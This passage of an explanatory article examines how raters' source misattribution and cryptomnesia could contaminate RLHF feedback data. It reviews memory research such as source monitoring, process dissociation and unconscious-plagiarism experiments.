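# Source Misattribution in Human Raters and the Contamination of Feedback Data

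## What is source misattribution, and how could it enter human feedback?

Source misattribution is a memory error in which a person recalls an idea, a fact or a judgment but assigns it to the wrong origin. For example, someone tells a joke to the friend they heard it from, or a witness reports a detail from a newspaper as something they saw. The error matters for artificial intelligence because companies that build language models pay raters (also called labelers, annotators, graders or judges) to judge what the models write, then use those judgments to train and test models. If a rater mistakes something a model wrote for their own knowledge, data that developers regard as human will contain content or errors from a model, a problem called contamination.

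Suppose a rater grades science answers. On Monday, a model's answer says that a wing lifts an aeroplane because the air flowing over the curved top has farther to go and must speed up to meet the air underneath at the back edge. This is wrong, because the two streams need not meet, and the upper one gets there first. The rater is unsure and gives a middling grade. On Friday, the rater writes a reference answer about flight, which a developer will use to check other answers. The explanation about the two streams comes to mind easily and feels like something known since school, so the rater includes it. Any model that repeats the mistake will then be rewarded on a test that is supposed to rest on human knowledge. The rater has not cheated and would deny having copied anything. A reader of the reference answer could not easily discover that the explanation came from a model, because plenty of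 people did learn it at school.

### Memory for content and memory for origin

Item memory is remembering that one has met a piece of content before, and source memory is remembering where, when or how one met it. On Friday the rater still remembers the sentence about the wing, and might well recognise it on a screen, but has forgotten that it came from Monday's answer. Huang and Shanks (2021), in *Examining the relationship between processing fluency and memory for source information*, say it is widely accepted that source tests are harder than item tests, and cite evidence that poor attention during learning damages source memory more than item memory. Experimenters can measure the two separately. Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Memory Gap*, showed people ideas a week after a writing session, asked whether they remembered working on each one, and then asked whether they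 had produced it alone or with a chatbot.

The standard explanation of how people answer that second kind of question is the source monitoring framework, which Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay (1993), in *Source Monitoring*, applied to topics including eyewitness testimony and the absorption of fiction into fact. Source monitoring is the process by which people infer the origin of something that comes to mind. They have to infer it because, as Johnson and Mitchell explain in their encyclopedia entry *Source Monitoring*, a memory typically has no label that specifies what it is a memory of. People instead compare the memory's features (sights, sounds, place, time, feelings and traces of thinking) with what they expect of memories from different sources. A memory rich in visual detail probably comes from something the person saw, while one that consists mostly of the effort of working something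 out probably comes from the person's own thinking.

The comparison goes wrong because the categories overlap. For example, some dreams are more vivid than some waking events. People also usually make the attribution quickly and without deliberation. They can do it slowly, by retrieving more information and reasoning about it, as when someone clearly remembers Frank talking at a party but rejects the memory after recalling that Frank was out of town that week. But they tend to do this only when a mistake would have serious consequences. Johnson and Mitchell list several conditions that raise the error rate: divided attention during the event or while remembering it, similarity between the sources, lax standards of evidence and shortage of time. The same processes produce correct and incorrect attributions, so an error may feel no different from a correct attribution.

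When the distinctive features are weak, people fall back on how familiar the content seems and how easily it comes to mind. Zindulka and colleagues suggest that this fallback is especially unreliable with language models, whose prose is so fluent that readers may take the ease of processing it as a sign that they produced it themselves. This hypothesis is plausible, but ease of processing can also accompany good source memory. In Huang and Shanks's experiments, people studied words in different presentations and later identified them as they gradually became clear on a screen. They identified the words faster on trials where they went on to remember the source correctly. Ease of processing can mislead people when it has some other cause, such as polished writing or a third reading of the same claim.

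Applying this to raters is an inference, but the framework gives specific grounds for it. A rater reads hundreds of answers in the same font and window, so little perceptual detail distinguishes one answer from another. Checking an explanation also means following its steps, testing it against examples and perhaps rephrasing it. This leaves the same traces of mental work that people normally take as a sign that a thought was their own. And a rater deciding whether an answer is good has little reason to ask where their standard came from. However, critical reading is more attentive than casual reading, and attention helps source memory.

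### Cryptomnesia

The best-known form of source misattribution is cryptomnesia, or inadvertent plagiarism, which Gingerich and Sullivan (2013), in *Claiming hidden memories as one's own ideas*, define as claiming another's idea as one's own with no recollection of having been exposed to it before. They consider source monitoring the most plausible explanation. The psychiatrist Théodore Flournoy introduced the term around 1900 in a study of Hélène Smith, a medium whose messages from the beyond he traced to buried memories. In a similar case from 1874, the medium Stainton Moses believed he was in contact with two brothers who had recently died in India, but everything he could supply about them had appeared in newspapers the week before. Laboratory experiments on the effect began only in 1989, with groups of people who took turns naming examples of a category.

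Cryptomnesia is narrower than source misattribution. The rater on Friday shows cryptomnesia if they believe they have just thought of the wing explanation. If they believe a physics teacher told them, they have misattributed the source without claiming the idea as their own. Reference answers call for facts more often than for original ideas, so wrongly crediting a teacher may be the more common error in rating work. Both errors affect the data in the same way, but asking raters whether they came up with a claim themselves would not uncover the second, since a rater who credits a teacher will sincerely answer no.

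### How human judgments become training data

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that human raters prefer. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the standard version in their statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers take a model that has already learned to predict text and train it to follow instructions using demonstrations, which are prompts paired with good answers. They then have the model produce two or more answers to the same prompt and ask raters which is better. Raters find this much easier than writing an ideal answer, and it suits qualities like tone or harmlessness, for which no single correct text exists.

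From the comparisons developers train a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a score in place of a person. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, is that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores r(A) and r(B):

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Two answers with equal scores have an even chance of being chosen, and a one-point lead gives A about a 73% chance. Training adjusts the scores to fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. Finally, developers adjust the language model so that its answers earn high scores, with a penalty for straying too far from the original model.

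The formula has no term for a rater's reasons. Suppose one rater prefers answer A because they understand aerodynamics well, and another because A agrees with something a model told them on Monday. Both choices enter the training data as the same label. The reward model then applies the patterns it learns from such labels to answers that no person reads.

### What developers are paying for

A judgment is independent if its errors do not depend on the errors of the model being judged or of other raters. Independence is different from accuracy, and it is useful when developers combine judgments. If eleven raters each answer a factual question correctly 70% of the time and their errors are unrelated, a majority vote is right about 92% of the time. If they are all right or wrong together because they learned the answer from the same place, the vote is right 70% of the time, the same as for a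 single rater.

How much raters' independence matters also depends on their role. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles that developers tend to conflate. Raters may extend the designers' own judgments to cases the designers have no time for. They may supply evidence, either about facts or about what a community believes. Or they may have some authority to decide how a system should behave, as representatives of the public. Raters who supply evidence must be independent, since a rater who repeats a model's belief adds no new reason to hold it. Raters who extend the designers' judgments are supposed to agree with one another, but because they follow the designers' instructions, not because the model under review has influenced them. Raters with authority would represent the public poorly if they had absorbed their opinions from the system they regulate.

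Coyne also describes the two common ways of validating labels: comparing them with "gold" labels that the designers supply, and measuring how far raters agree with one another. The second check could miss misattribution, because raters who have read the same model's outputs and absorbed the same mistake will agree more. A developer who treats agreement as a sign of quality will then judge their labels to be good.

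Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, estimates that a single piece of human preference data costs about a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars, while a label from an AI model costs less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human data is "high-noise and low-bias" and model-made data is the reverse. Collecting more labels reduces noise, which is scatter, but it only makes bias, which is error in a consistent direction, look more certain. A developer who pays more for human data is paying to avoid the model's bias, and misattribution would take away that benefit.

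Human raters can differ systematically even without any apparent AI influence. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists independently rated 360 AI responses on mental health. Their agreement on a standard index ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, below the usual minimum of 0.40, and interviews showed that the differences came from coherent but incompatible clinical philosophies. The panel was tiny and mental health is a hard domain, but the result is a reason not to treat every disagreement as random. Any effect of exposure to models would add to the systematic differences that raters already have.

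### Where raters meet model output

Exposure means that a rater has seen a model's answer, suggestion, critique or label before giving a judgment. Some exposure is unavoidable because raters must read both answers to compare them. In an example that Liu and colleagues take from a public preference dataset, a user asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers Jacob Zuma. Another names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that the information may be out of date. The rater preferred the second answer, but had to read the first to reject it. Lambert points out that a preferred answer is often merely better than the alternatives, and that every answer may be wrong. Even a rater who judges every comparison correctly can therefore read many false statements and mark some of them as preferred.

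Developers may also deliberately show raters model output, to save time or to help with hard cases. A labelling tool can suggest a label for the rater to confirm or change. A model can write a critique listing an answer's faults before the rater grades it. Or the rater can edit a model's draft into a demonstration. As Zindulka and colleagues observe of writing tools, editing produces a text in which human and machine wording look alike, so the text no longer shows who wrote what.

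A rater's earlier work is another possible source of misattribution. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes RLHF in production as a process in which developers keep updating preference data and reward models. According to Lambert, vendors typically deliver preference data in weekly batches over about six weeks, and Meta's Llama 2 went through 14 stages of collection. Developers want the comparisons to come from the current family of models, because such data trains those models best. A rater who stays on a project may therefore read the same family's output for weeks, with its recurring habits and perhaps mistakes. Lambert lists the effect of repetitive labelling on a rater's own preferences among the field's open questions.

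Lastly, raters use chatbots outside their rating tasks. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites a 2023 estimate that 30 to 40% of crowdworkers relied on language models to produce text, and a 2025 study in which 34% of participants on the recruitment platform Prolific reported using them for open-ended questions. These figures describe online workers in general and mostly concern knowing use, such as pasting in a chatbot's answer, where the worker has not forgotten the source. Still, they show that a developer cannot assume raters encounter AI only through the task. A rater who asked a chatbot about aeroplane wings last month can use what it said when judging a response, and no project log records that earlier conversation.

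How much of this exposure wastes raters' paid work, and how much is harmless, depends on three questions. The first is whether raters forget that a remembered claim came from a model. Much of the laboratory evidence on forgetting sources comes from people who studied word lists or traded ideas, not from people who were rating anything. The second is whether exposure changes raters' judgments. A person can forget a source without acting on what they remember, and can also follow a model's suggestion while knowing where it came from. The third is whether the changes favour the model, so that raters give its errors higher marks or repeat them in the answers used to test it. A rater who learns a correct fact from a model may write a better reference answer, even though that answer is no longer independent evidence.

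## How does it differ from anchoring, deference and learning?

A rater can agree with a model without having forgotten where an idea came from. They may have copied its suggested score because they trusted it, or read its argument and found it convincing. An experiment that finds only that raters lean towards a model's view doesn't show which influence caused this. Developers need to know, because a measure that stops one influence may not stop another. For example, hiding a suggested score until the rater has judged does nothing about a claim the rater read earlier.

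### What a rater can misattribute

Raters comparing two answers can misattribute a fact, an objection or a standard that they remember from earlier. They don't mistake the answers themselves for their own work, because both are on the screen and the raters know that models wrote them. The rater in the wing example may mark an answer down for leaving out the supposed fact about two streams of air, which came from Monday's answer. Another rater may have read a model's critique that faulted a medical answer for ignoring children's doses. A week later, they raise the same objection to a different answer and believe they spotted the gap themselves.

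Standards are harder to classify. Misattribution applies when a rater remembers a rule they could put into words, such as "a good answer states its assumptions first", and credits it to the wrong source. If a rater reads hundreds of answers with headings and slowly comes to like headings, their taste has changed, but they haven't mistaken the source of any particular memory. To find misattribution in comparisons, researchers would need the label, the rater's reasons and a record of what the rater had read before.

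### Four other explanations

Suppose a labelling tool displays a model's suggested score of eight out of ten beside an answer, and a rater who would otherwise have given five gives seven. This could be anchoring, in which a person's judgment shifts towards a number they have seen. Anchoring can occur even when people know the number is arbitrary.

The rater might instead have deferred to the model, thinking it was probably more reliable on physics than they were. Deference is sometimes reasonable. Psychologists call it automation bias when people rely on a machine more than its record justifies and stop looking for evidence that it is wrong.

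The illusory truth effect is the tendency to judge a repeated claim truer than a new one. A rater who has read the story about the two streams in six answers may find it more believable in the seventh, even though six answers from one model are hardly better evidence than one. One explanation is that people take familiarity as a sign of truth. Another is that they compare a claim with what they remember and find that it matches what they read earlier.

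Finally, the rater may have learned something, which means the model gave a good reason and the rater now holds it. For instance, the rater might drop the two-streams story because the model pointed out that smoke in a wind tunnel shows the upper stream arriving first.

| Explanation | Does the rater know the model influenced them? | Does it need a delay? | What would distinguish it? |
|---|---|---|---|
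| Anchoring | Often not | No | It persists when raters believe the number is random |
| Deference | Yes | No | It fades when raters learn that the model is unreliable |
| Illusory truth | Usually not | It needs an earlier reading, which may be minutes old | It can occur in raters who still remember the source |
| Learning | Usually at first, though they may forget | No | The rater can apply the reason to a new case, and gives up the claim if the reason fails |
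| Source misattribution | No | Yes, the output must be out of view | The rater names a wrong origin, and a reminder of the true one changes how far they trust the claim |

An experiment that shows raters a suggested label and records their answers immediately can therefore detect anchoring and deference, but it is poorly suited to detecting misattribution.

The explanations can also combine. Repetition may make a claim feel familiar, and a rater who has forgotten that the repetition came from a model has no reason to discount the feeling. A rater can also learn from a model and misattribute what they learned, because the reasons for a belief are separate from where the rater thinks it came from. One experiment in *Contexts of Cryptomnesia* found that distraction affected how readily people claimed others' responses, so distraction could help separate learning from misattribution. A distracted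 rater should be worse at following a model's reasons but more likely to lose track of who gave them. If distraction increased the amount of model content in reference answers, learning would be a poor explanation.

### Believing and feeling that an idea is one's own

*Cryptomnesia: A three-factor account* (McCarroll and Sant'Anna, 2023) starts from the puzzle that people with cryptomnesia take themselves to be imagining something, yet its content comes from memory. It treats cryptomnesia as "a mnemonic phenomenon that involves imagination", so it has to explain both what makes the experience a case of memory and what imagination contributes. This account fits a rater who thinks up an objection better than one who recalls a "fact" from school.

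*Two levels of confusion between imagination and memory* compares cryptomnesia with a thought experiment from 1966. A painter sets out to paint an imaginary farmyard, and his parents recognise it as a place he saw once as a child. He believes he is imagining, and it feels that way to him too. One of these errors can occur without the other. A patient known as R.B. could picture studying with his friends and knew that this was a memory, but it felt to him like something he had imagined.

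Similarly, a developer who shows a rater Monday's log may convince them that the wing explanation came from a model, but the explanation may still feel like school knowledge. Questioning can also introduce errors. In another of the paper's invented cases, a painter's sister wrongly persuades him that a house he made up belonged to their aunt. If a developer presses a rater about AI influence, the rater might likewise "remember" reading something in a model's answer that they actually learned at school.

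Definitions of cryptomnesia also differ over whose idea the person repeats. Arnould's online vocabulary entry, *cryptomnesia*, includes content that people produced themselves earlier and now take to be new. By that definition, a rater who reuses their own old objection, believing it is new, shows cryptomnesia but adds nothing from a model to the data.

### Measuring an influence that people cannot report

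Asking raters whether a model influenced them cannot measure an influence they are unaware of. The psychologist Larry Jacoby addressed this problem with tasks in which deliberate and automatic memory push people towards opposite answers. *Attention, memory and consciousness* (Balota, 2026) recounts the best-known example, a 1989 experiment. People read aloud 40 names, such as Sebastian Weisdorf, and the experimenters then told them that none of these people was famous. Later they judged the fame of famous names, names from the list and new names that were not famous. Anyone who remembered that a name was on the list could be sure it was not famous. People who had read the list with full attention called its names famous less often than the new ones. People who had been monitoring a series of digits while they read called the listed names famous more often than the new ones, because they found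 the names familiar without knowing why and mistook that familiarity for fame.

Deference and learning cannot explain this, because the experimenters had told participants only that the names were not famous. A version for raters could use false claims from a model. The experimenter would tell raters that every claim was false, then compare how often their reference answers included these claims with how often they included false claims the raters had never read. If the claims they had read appeared more often, that would suggest automatic memory, although it could reflect illusory truth as well as misattribution.

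In another experiment from 1989, Jacoby and a colleague flashed a word just before each item in a recognition test. When the flash was too brief to notice, people more often said that a new word had been on the study list if it matched the flashed word. When the flash lasted half a second, they rejected such words more often than usual, apparently because they could see why the word seemed familiar and allowed for it. This is some reason to worry more about output a rater read last week than about output on the rater's screen.

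Jacoby's process dissociation procedure (1991) turns this approach into a measurement. Let R be the chance that a person recollects meeting an item, and F the chance that the item comes to mind automatically or seems familiar. An inclusion test lets both processes produce the item. In an exclusion test people must leave the item out if they recollect where it came from, so it appears only when F operates and R fails. If the two processes are independent:

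Inclusion = R + F − (R × F)

Exclusion = F × (1 − R)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives R, and F is then Exclusion / (1 − R).

Suppose raters have read a set of claims in a model's answers. When told to use anything they know, they include 60% of the claims in their reference answers. When told to leave out anything a model wrote, they still include 20%. R is 60% − 20% = 40%, and F is 20% / 60%, or about 33%. Raters would have written some of these claims anyway, so the experimenter also needs the rate for similar claims the raters never saw.

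In a review of 20 studies, Jacoby and colleagues found that factors such as divided attention or old age changed estimates of recollection (R) by 0.24 on average, but estimates of familiarity (F) by only 0.002. If the same holds for raters, tiredness or haste would weaken the recollection that lets them exclude a model's claims, but those claims would still come to mind just as easily.

The main dispute is over whether the two processes are independent. In the invented example, F is 33% only if they are. If every claim that raters recollect also comes to mind automatically, the same two percentages imply that F is 60%. If the processes never operate on the same claim, F is 20%. There is also evidence that F is not purely automatic. In *Some Problems With the Process-Dissociation Approach to Memory*, estimates of familiarity changed with the mix of items on the test and with whether people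 took it under divided attention.

Curran and Hintzman found another anomaly, in which longer study raised recollection but lowered familiarity. Jacoby replied that people may have written down the first word that came to mind and then checked whether they recognised it. When instructions discouraged this check, the results fitted his assumptions. His reply is less reassuring for rating work, where it is natural to write a reference answer first and check it afterwards. Hollins, Lange and colleagues (2016), in *Giving and stealing ideas in memory*, found that both early selection and late correction affect source errors in recall. Raters could therefore make mistakes when searching their memory or when checking what they find. The procedure could still show that raters fail to keep model content out, but the exact size of F would depend on assumptions that psychologists dispute.

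### Three hard cases

Suppose a rater reads a model's claim, confirms it in a textbook and later forgets that the model mentioned it. If they then credit the textbook, they have made no important error, because their belief now rests on the textbook. The claim would still count as a failure on an exclusion test, since the rater cannot recollect that the model made it. The model may also still influence which topics the rater covers. If raters look up only the points that models raise, their reference answers could be accurate and still omit whatever the models omit.

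An aeronautical engineer might read a model's correct explanation of lift on Monday and write the same explanation on Friday, believing it has just occurred to them. They may well have misattributed it, but they would have written it anyway, so the data are no different. The origin can also be unclear, as when a rater learned something at school, forgot it and relearned it from the model. Many philosophers hold that relearning can never count as remembering, but Álvarez argues in *Remembering and relearning* that several theories of memory allow the two to overlap. In either case, the data change only if the rater would have written something different without the model's answer. A rater's assurance that they would have written the same thing is weak evidence, because someone who had unknowingly taken the claim from the model would say so too. Researchers can estimate the effect across a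 group by choosing at random which raters see the model's answer.

A third rater remembers that a claim came from a model but says they verified it, when they only read it through and found it plausible. This is still source misattribution, which covers judgments as well as facts, because the rater wrongly credits their confidence in the claim to their own checking. It would look like deference to an observer, but the rater would deny deferring, much as people in choice-blindness experiments defend choices they never made. A record of whether the rater had opened a reference work might expose the mistake, but asking where the claim came from would not, because the rater would answer correctly.

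### Does origin matter if the judgment is correct?

One could object that developers want correct labels and should not care where they come from. A rater who has learned from a model how wings produce lift will grade physics answers better, and discarding their labels would make the data worse. This objection holds for some work. If a developer can test an answer another way, such as by running code, the origin of the rater's opinion matters little. It also matters little for raters who, in Coyne's scheme, extend the designers' judgments, as long as they apply the instructions as the designers would.

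But developers often collect feedback because they do not know which outputs are correct. They use it to check the model, which works only if raters disagree with the model when it is wrong. An auditor who copies a company's figures into the audit is right whenever the company is, but never finds an error. Similarly, if raters take their facts from the model, their labels can be accurate when the model is, but they will not help developers find its errors.

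Philosophers of memory draw a related distinction between the accuracy of a memory and the reliability of the process that produced it. *Confabulating, Misremembering, Relearning* presents a theory on which a reliable process sometimes produces a false memory, as when people who correctly recognise many words from a list also "recognise" a related word that was not there. An unreliable process can also produce a true memory by luck. A reference answer that is correct only because the model was correct has a similar weakness, since nothing in the rater's process would have kept out a false claim.

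Accuracy is an even weaker defence when raters have the authority to decide how a system should behave, because there may be no correct answer for their opinions to match.

This reply also applies to deference and learning, since a rater who knowingly follows the model does not independently check its claims either. But that rater can report relying on the model, and the developer can then ask someone else, whereas a rater who has misattributed the claim does not know there is anything to report.

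## When do people claim other people's ideas as their own?

In a typical psychology experiment on this question, students think up ideas together while an experimenter records who suggested each one. If a student later claims someone else's idea, researchers can detect the mistake from the record, even if the student sincerely believes the claim and would not report an error. The participants in these experiments were not rating AI output, so any conclusions about raters are inferences.

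### The three-stage experiment

In 1989 Alan Brown, a psychologist at Southern Methodist University, and his student Dana Murphy published the first experiments of this kind, and most later researchers have adapted their design. Members of a group first take turns naming examples of a category, such as sports, without repeating one another. Each person then does the recall-own task, where they try to list only the examples they gave. Finally, in the generate-new task, each person tries to think of examples that nobody gave.

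The two tests detect different mistakes. Suppose Anna said "badminton" and Ben later lists it among his own examples. Ben has made a claiming error, because he is right that the word came up but wrong about who said it. If Ben instead offers "badminton" as a new example, he may have forgotten that anyone said it. Researchers call both mistakes unconscious plagiarism.

Brown and Murphy's participants claimed other people's examples as their own in 3 to 9% of cases, according to Plagiarism Today's *Is Cryptomnesia Real?* (2018). According to Elliman's *Understanding Unconscious Plagiarism* (2009), the 9% came from the task of generating new examples, but participants copied one another more than chance would predict at every stage, including the first. Participants rarely offered their own old examples as new ones. A book passage reproduced in The Marginalian (2014) says that people plagiarised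 more when they wrote their answers than when they spoke them. However, all the participants had heard the original examples, so we can't tell from this study whether the results apply to people who read them, as raters do.

These early figures may be too high. Brown and Murphy made people fill every space, so anyone who had given four examples had to recall four. Hollins and colleagues point out that a person who remembers only three may then add a fourth that they suspect, or even know, was someone else's. But the errors persisted when later researchers let people leave spaces blank. Brédart, Lampinen and Defeldre (2003), in *Phenomenal characteristics of cryptomnesia*, left the number of answers open and asked people how confident they were. People were less confident in plagiarised answers than in correct ones, but were still highly certain of a large proportion of the plagiarised ones.

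A repeated answer can also be a coincidence, because Ben might have thought of badminton without Anna's help. *In Search of Inadvertent Plagiarism* (Tenpenny, Keriazakos and colleagues, 1998) dealt with this by using made-up examples for some categories and real ones for others. People repeated the real examples more often than chance would predict, but they didn't repeat the made-up ones. Perhaps hearing a familiar word like "badminton" makes it easier to think of, while a made-up word reminds people where they heard it because it can only have come from the session. If so, raters are more likely to absorb a claim that already sounds half familiar, like the story about two streams of air, than an argument unlike any they have met. But people also claim other people's creative ideas, so novelty doesn't always prevent the mistake.

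### A computer as the partner

In Marsh and Bower's *Eliciting cryptomnesia* (1993), people took turns with a "computer partner", rather than a group, to find words in four word-search puzzles. They then tried to recall the words they had found and to find new ones. They plagiarised substantially more than Brown and Murphy's participants had, possibly because both players searched the same grid, so the computer's words looked much like their own. People claimed words they had watched the computer find, even though it didn't explain anything or try to persuade them, so this mistake doesn't require a human partner.

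Marsh and Bower explained their results with a relative-strength model, in which every item in memory has a single strength. On average, a person's own items are strongest, their partner's are weaker, and new items are weakest. People judge where an item came from by comparing its strength with two thresholds. Suppose someone treats anything above 6 as their own, anything between 3 and 6 as their partner's, and anything below 3 as new. If a partner's word has an unusually high strength of 7, the person makes a claiming error. If a partner's word has faded to 2, it seems new, so the person may offer it in the generate-new task.

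Marsh and Joshua Landau tested this in 1995 by timing how quickly people recognised strings of letters as words, a common measure of how active a word is in memory. People responded faster to the partner's words that they later plagiarised than to those they did not. In a second test, the computer supplied its solutions either 20 minutes before or 20 minutes after the person did. As the model predicted, people plagiarised more when their own solutions came first and had longer to fade.

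The model explains plagiarism by how strongly people remember something, while the source monitoring framework explains it by which details they remember and how carefully they weigh them. The two accounts lead to different predictions about what people can do with someone else's idea without later claiming it as their own, and researchers have tested these predictions in experiments on improving ideas.

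### Delay, distraction and attention to origins

People are more likely to claim other people's ideas as their own as time passes. In one experiment by Hollins and colleagues, pairs of people named items in categories such as fruit and kitchen utensils. Later, they each tried to list the items they had named themselves, leaving out any they were unsure of. The share of listed items that had actually come from their partner was 5.7% after a day and 13.4% after a week.

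A further experiment showed that people claimed more of their partner's ideas after a longer delay because they had become worse at rejecting them, not because more of them came to mind. People wrote down everything that came to mind while they tried to recall their own items, and put anything they thought was not theirs in a separate column. After a day, they wrote down an average of about 35 of their partner's items and accepted about 8% of these as their own. After a week, they wrote down only about 29 but accepted 29% of them.

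People's goals during the test also affect how often they claim others' ideas. Marsh, Landau and Hicks (1997) had people propose solutions to practical problems and later think of new solutions. As Elliman recounts, people confused sources more when they were busy inventing solutions than when their main task was to say where ideas came from. They plagiarised less when told to monitor the source of their ideas carefully, and more when they had little time. They also plagiarised less when tested alone with the experimenter than in a more anonymous setting, probably because they applied stricter standards.

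Raters who write reference answers under time pressure work in conditions much like those that produced more errors. Repeatedly recalling something without considering where it came from may also increase errors. In *Erroneous memories arising from repeated attempts to remember*, people saw some pictures, imagined others and then tried several times to recall them all. With each attempt they remembered more pictures, but they also mistook more of the imagined ones for ones they had seen. The increase in these mistakes was especially large when earlier attempts had not required people to think about the source, and it occurred whether or not the test forced them to answer.

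The three experiments in *Contexts of Cryptomnesia* found that distraction, similarity between the sources and the setting of recall all affected how often people claimed others' ideas. People claimed more ideas from a partner of their own sex, and more when they recalled alone than when their partner was present. *Social influences on unconscious plagiarism and anti-plagiarism* later found that a partner's presence did not change which ideas came to mind, but made people less willing to report them as fitting the task. The effects of the partner's sex and presence both disappeared when people had to list their own ideas and their partner's at the same time. People who are already sorting ideas by origin apparently gain little from another reminder that someone else was involved.

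### Improving someone else's idea

Someone who unknowingly steals an idea has probably spent time thinking about it and developing it, rather than just hearing it once. In *When elaboration leads to appropriation*, Stark, Perfect and Newstead (2005) of the University of Plymouth tested whether this makes the error more likely. After a group had produced ideas, people imagined and rated a quarter of them, thought of improvements to another quarter, and listened to a third quarter again. The last quarter didn't come up again before the test. Thinking of improvements was the only activity that led people to claim more of one another's ideas as their own.

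Perfect and Stark (2012), in *Unconscious Plagiarism in Recall*, give the fullest picture of this effect. In Experiment 1, groups of four students thought of unusual uses for a brick, a shoe, a paper clip and a button. Each student gave four uses for each object, so a group produced 64 ideas. The students then did one of four things with each idea:

- They wrote down three changes that would make them more likely to use it themselves.
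- They wrote down three changes that would make someone over 65 more likely to use it.
- They imagined it, then rated how easy it was to imagine and how effective it would be.
- They did nothing further with it.

A week later, the participants tried to recall their own ideas. The experimenters told them not to guess and let them leave spaces blank. Experiment 2 used the same procedure with less artificial topics, such as how to improve the students' university course or the city centre.

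| What students did with the ideas | Exp. 1: mean claiming errors | Exp. 1: share of recalled ideas that were other people's | Exp. 2: mean claiming errors | Exp. 2: share of recalled ideas that were other people's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 0.26 | 15.6% | 0.62 | 26.8% |
| Imagined and rated them | 0.50 | 15.6% | 0.66 | 21.7% |
| Improved them for their own use | 1.37 | 36.6% | 1.59 | 41.5% |
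| Improved them for an older person | 1.35 | 36.2% | 1.59 | 41.1% |

The small differences between untouched ideas and imagined ones were not statistically reliable, but the increase after improvement was reliable in both experiments. The size of the increase depends on the measure. In Experiment 1, the number of claiming errors rose about fivefold, from 0.26 to 1.36, while the share of recalled ideas that came from other people a little more than doubled. The share rose less because students also remembered more of their own ideas after improving them.

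Even after improving someone else's idea, people usually didn't claim it as their own. Each treatment covered 16 ideas, 12 of which came from other people, so students in Experiment 1 claimed about 2% of other people's untouched ideas and 11% of the ones they had improved. In Experiment 2 the figures were about 5% and 13%. Elliman reports similar results from a 2007 experiment by Stark and Perfect, in which people claimed 8.8% of the ideas they had improved, 3.3% of those they had imagined and 3.1% of those they had only encountered again.

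Perfect and Stark report that improving ideas twice led to as many as 13 times the usual number of plagiarised ideas in one of their earlier studies, and that a longer delay before the test also increased plagiarism. Neither repetition nor delay increased plagiarism of ideas that people had only imagined.

These experiments were small. Only 27 students finished the first 2012 experiment and 29 the second, and errors varied so much between people that the standard deviations were about as large as the averages. The improvement effect has appeared many times, but mainly in work from one laboratory. Elliman's experiment, which found it again in 37 people working in pairs, was a student project at the same university. Gingerich and Sullivan's review covers two decades of work on what makes people more prone to cryptomnesia. A large independent replication or a meta-analysis would give a better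 estimate of the effect's size.

Age is another reason for caution about student samples. *Plagiarism and unethical practices in literature* (Sinha, Singh and Kumar, 2009) summarises work by McCabe and colleagues (2007), who found that older adults plagiarised more than young ones on both tests. Differences in memory and in the ability to hold information in mind accounted for the gap on the generate-new task. But a 2011 free-recall study by Perfect, Defeldre and colleagues found no increase with age.

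### Why improving differs from rating

Perfect and Stark's explanation is that improving an idea takes the same kind of mental work as inventing one. To think of a use for a brick, a person searches for possibilities, rejects some and develops another. If someone else has already suggested a doorstop, the person might improve the idea by imagining carving the brick, painting it and mounting it on cork so that it doesn't scratch the floor, which also takes searching, rejecting and developing. A week later, they may have forgotten hearing the suggestion but still have some memory of working on the doorstop, and may take that memory as a sign that the idea was theirs.

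Someone who imagines and rates a brick as a doorstop is left with a picture of a brick beside a door and perhaps a memory of thinking it would work quite well. Neither resembles the experience of coming up with an idea. The students imagined and rated the same ideas, so the experiment can't show the effect of rating alone. They also gave short ratings on fixed questions, whereas some labellers explain their scores or rewrite the answer, which may be closer to improving an idea.

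The researchers tested several other explanations. One was that improved ideas seem more like one's own because they contain more detail. However, when people imagined ideas that somebody else had improved, they claimed them no more often than ideas that nobody had improved. Another was that people claim ideas because they have fitted them to their own tastes or homes. The students in 2012 made just as many errors with ideas they had adapted for a person over 65, which suggests that personal relevance was not the cause.

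Memory strength alone also cannot explain the results. In Experiment 1, students recalled significantly more of their own ideas after imagining them, and about as many as after improving them. If strength determined what people claimed, students should have wrongly claimed other people's ideas about as often after imagining them as after improving them, but they did not. This counts against the relative-strength model and supports the view that people judge an idea's origin by the kind of memory trace it left.

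Elliman also had people read some of their partner's ideas aloud, since hearing the ideas in their own voice might be confused with inventing them. She expected this to increase claiming errors, but only improving the ideas did. Older research gives more reason for concern about facts. In 1988 Wicklund, Reuter and Schiffmann asked people to translate or summarise simple but fairly unfamiliar ideas. Elliman reports that people afterwards claimed to have known the ideas already, and that the researchers expected the effect to be stronger the more a person felt they had given the idea a new form. A rater who puts a model's explanation into their own words is doing something similar.

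### Payment and careful checking

Stark and colleagues offered participants a financial reward for avoiding plagiarism, which should reduce errors if people claim other people's ideas because they don't bother to check. Errors fell slightly, but 75% of participants still claimed at least one idea that wasn't theirs in the recall-own task, and 92% repeated at least one old idea in the generate-new task. Nobody did well enough to earn the reward. The 75% is a poor measure of how often each person went wrong, because people gave many answers and a single error was enough to count them. The more useful result is that improvement still increased claiming errors despite the reward.

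In Stark and Perfect's 2007 experiment, people were shown the ideas, so they didn't have to recall them, and were asked where each had come from. They still claimed other people's ideas that they had improved. This seems to conflict with Marsh, Landau and Hicks's finding that attention to sources reduces plagiarism.

The two results are compatible because careful checking helps only if the evidence in memory is good. People inventing new solutions who stop to ask whether they have heard an idea before will often remember that they have. But people who have improved someone else's idea really do remember thinking about it, and can mistake that for having come up with it. Perfect and Stark suggest that these people either don't check beyond their first impression or learn nothing useful when they do. If the same is true of raters, telling them to be careful may help them recognize claims they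 have only read, but not the ones they worked on most.

### Credible sources and good ideas

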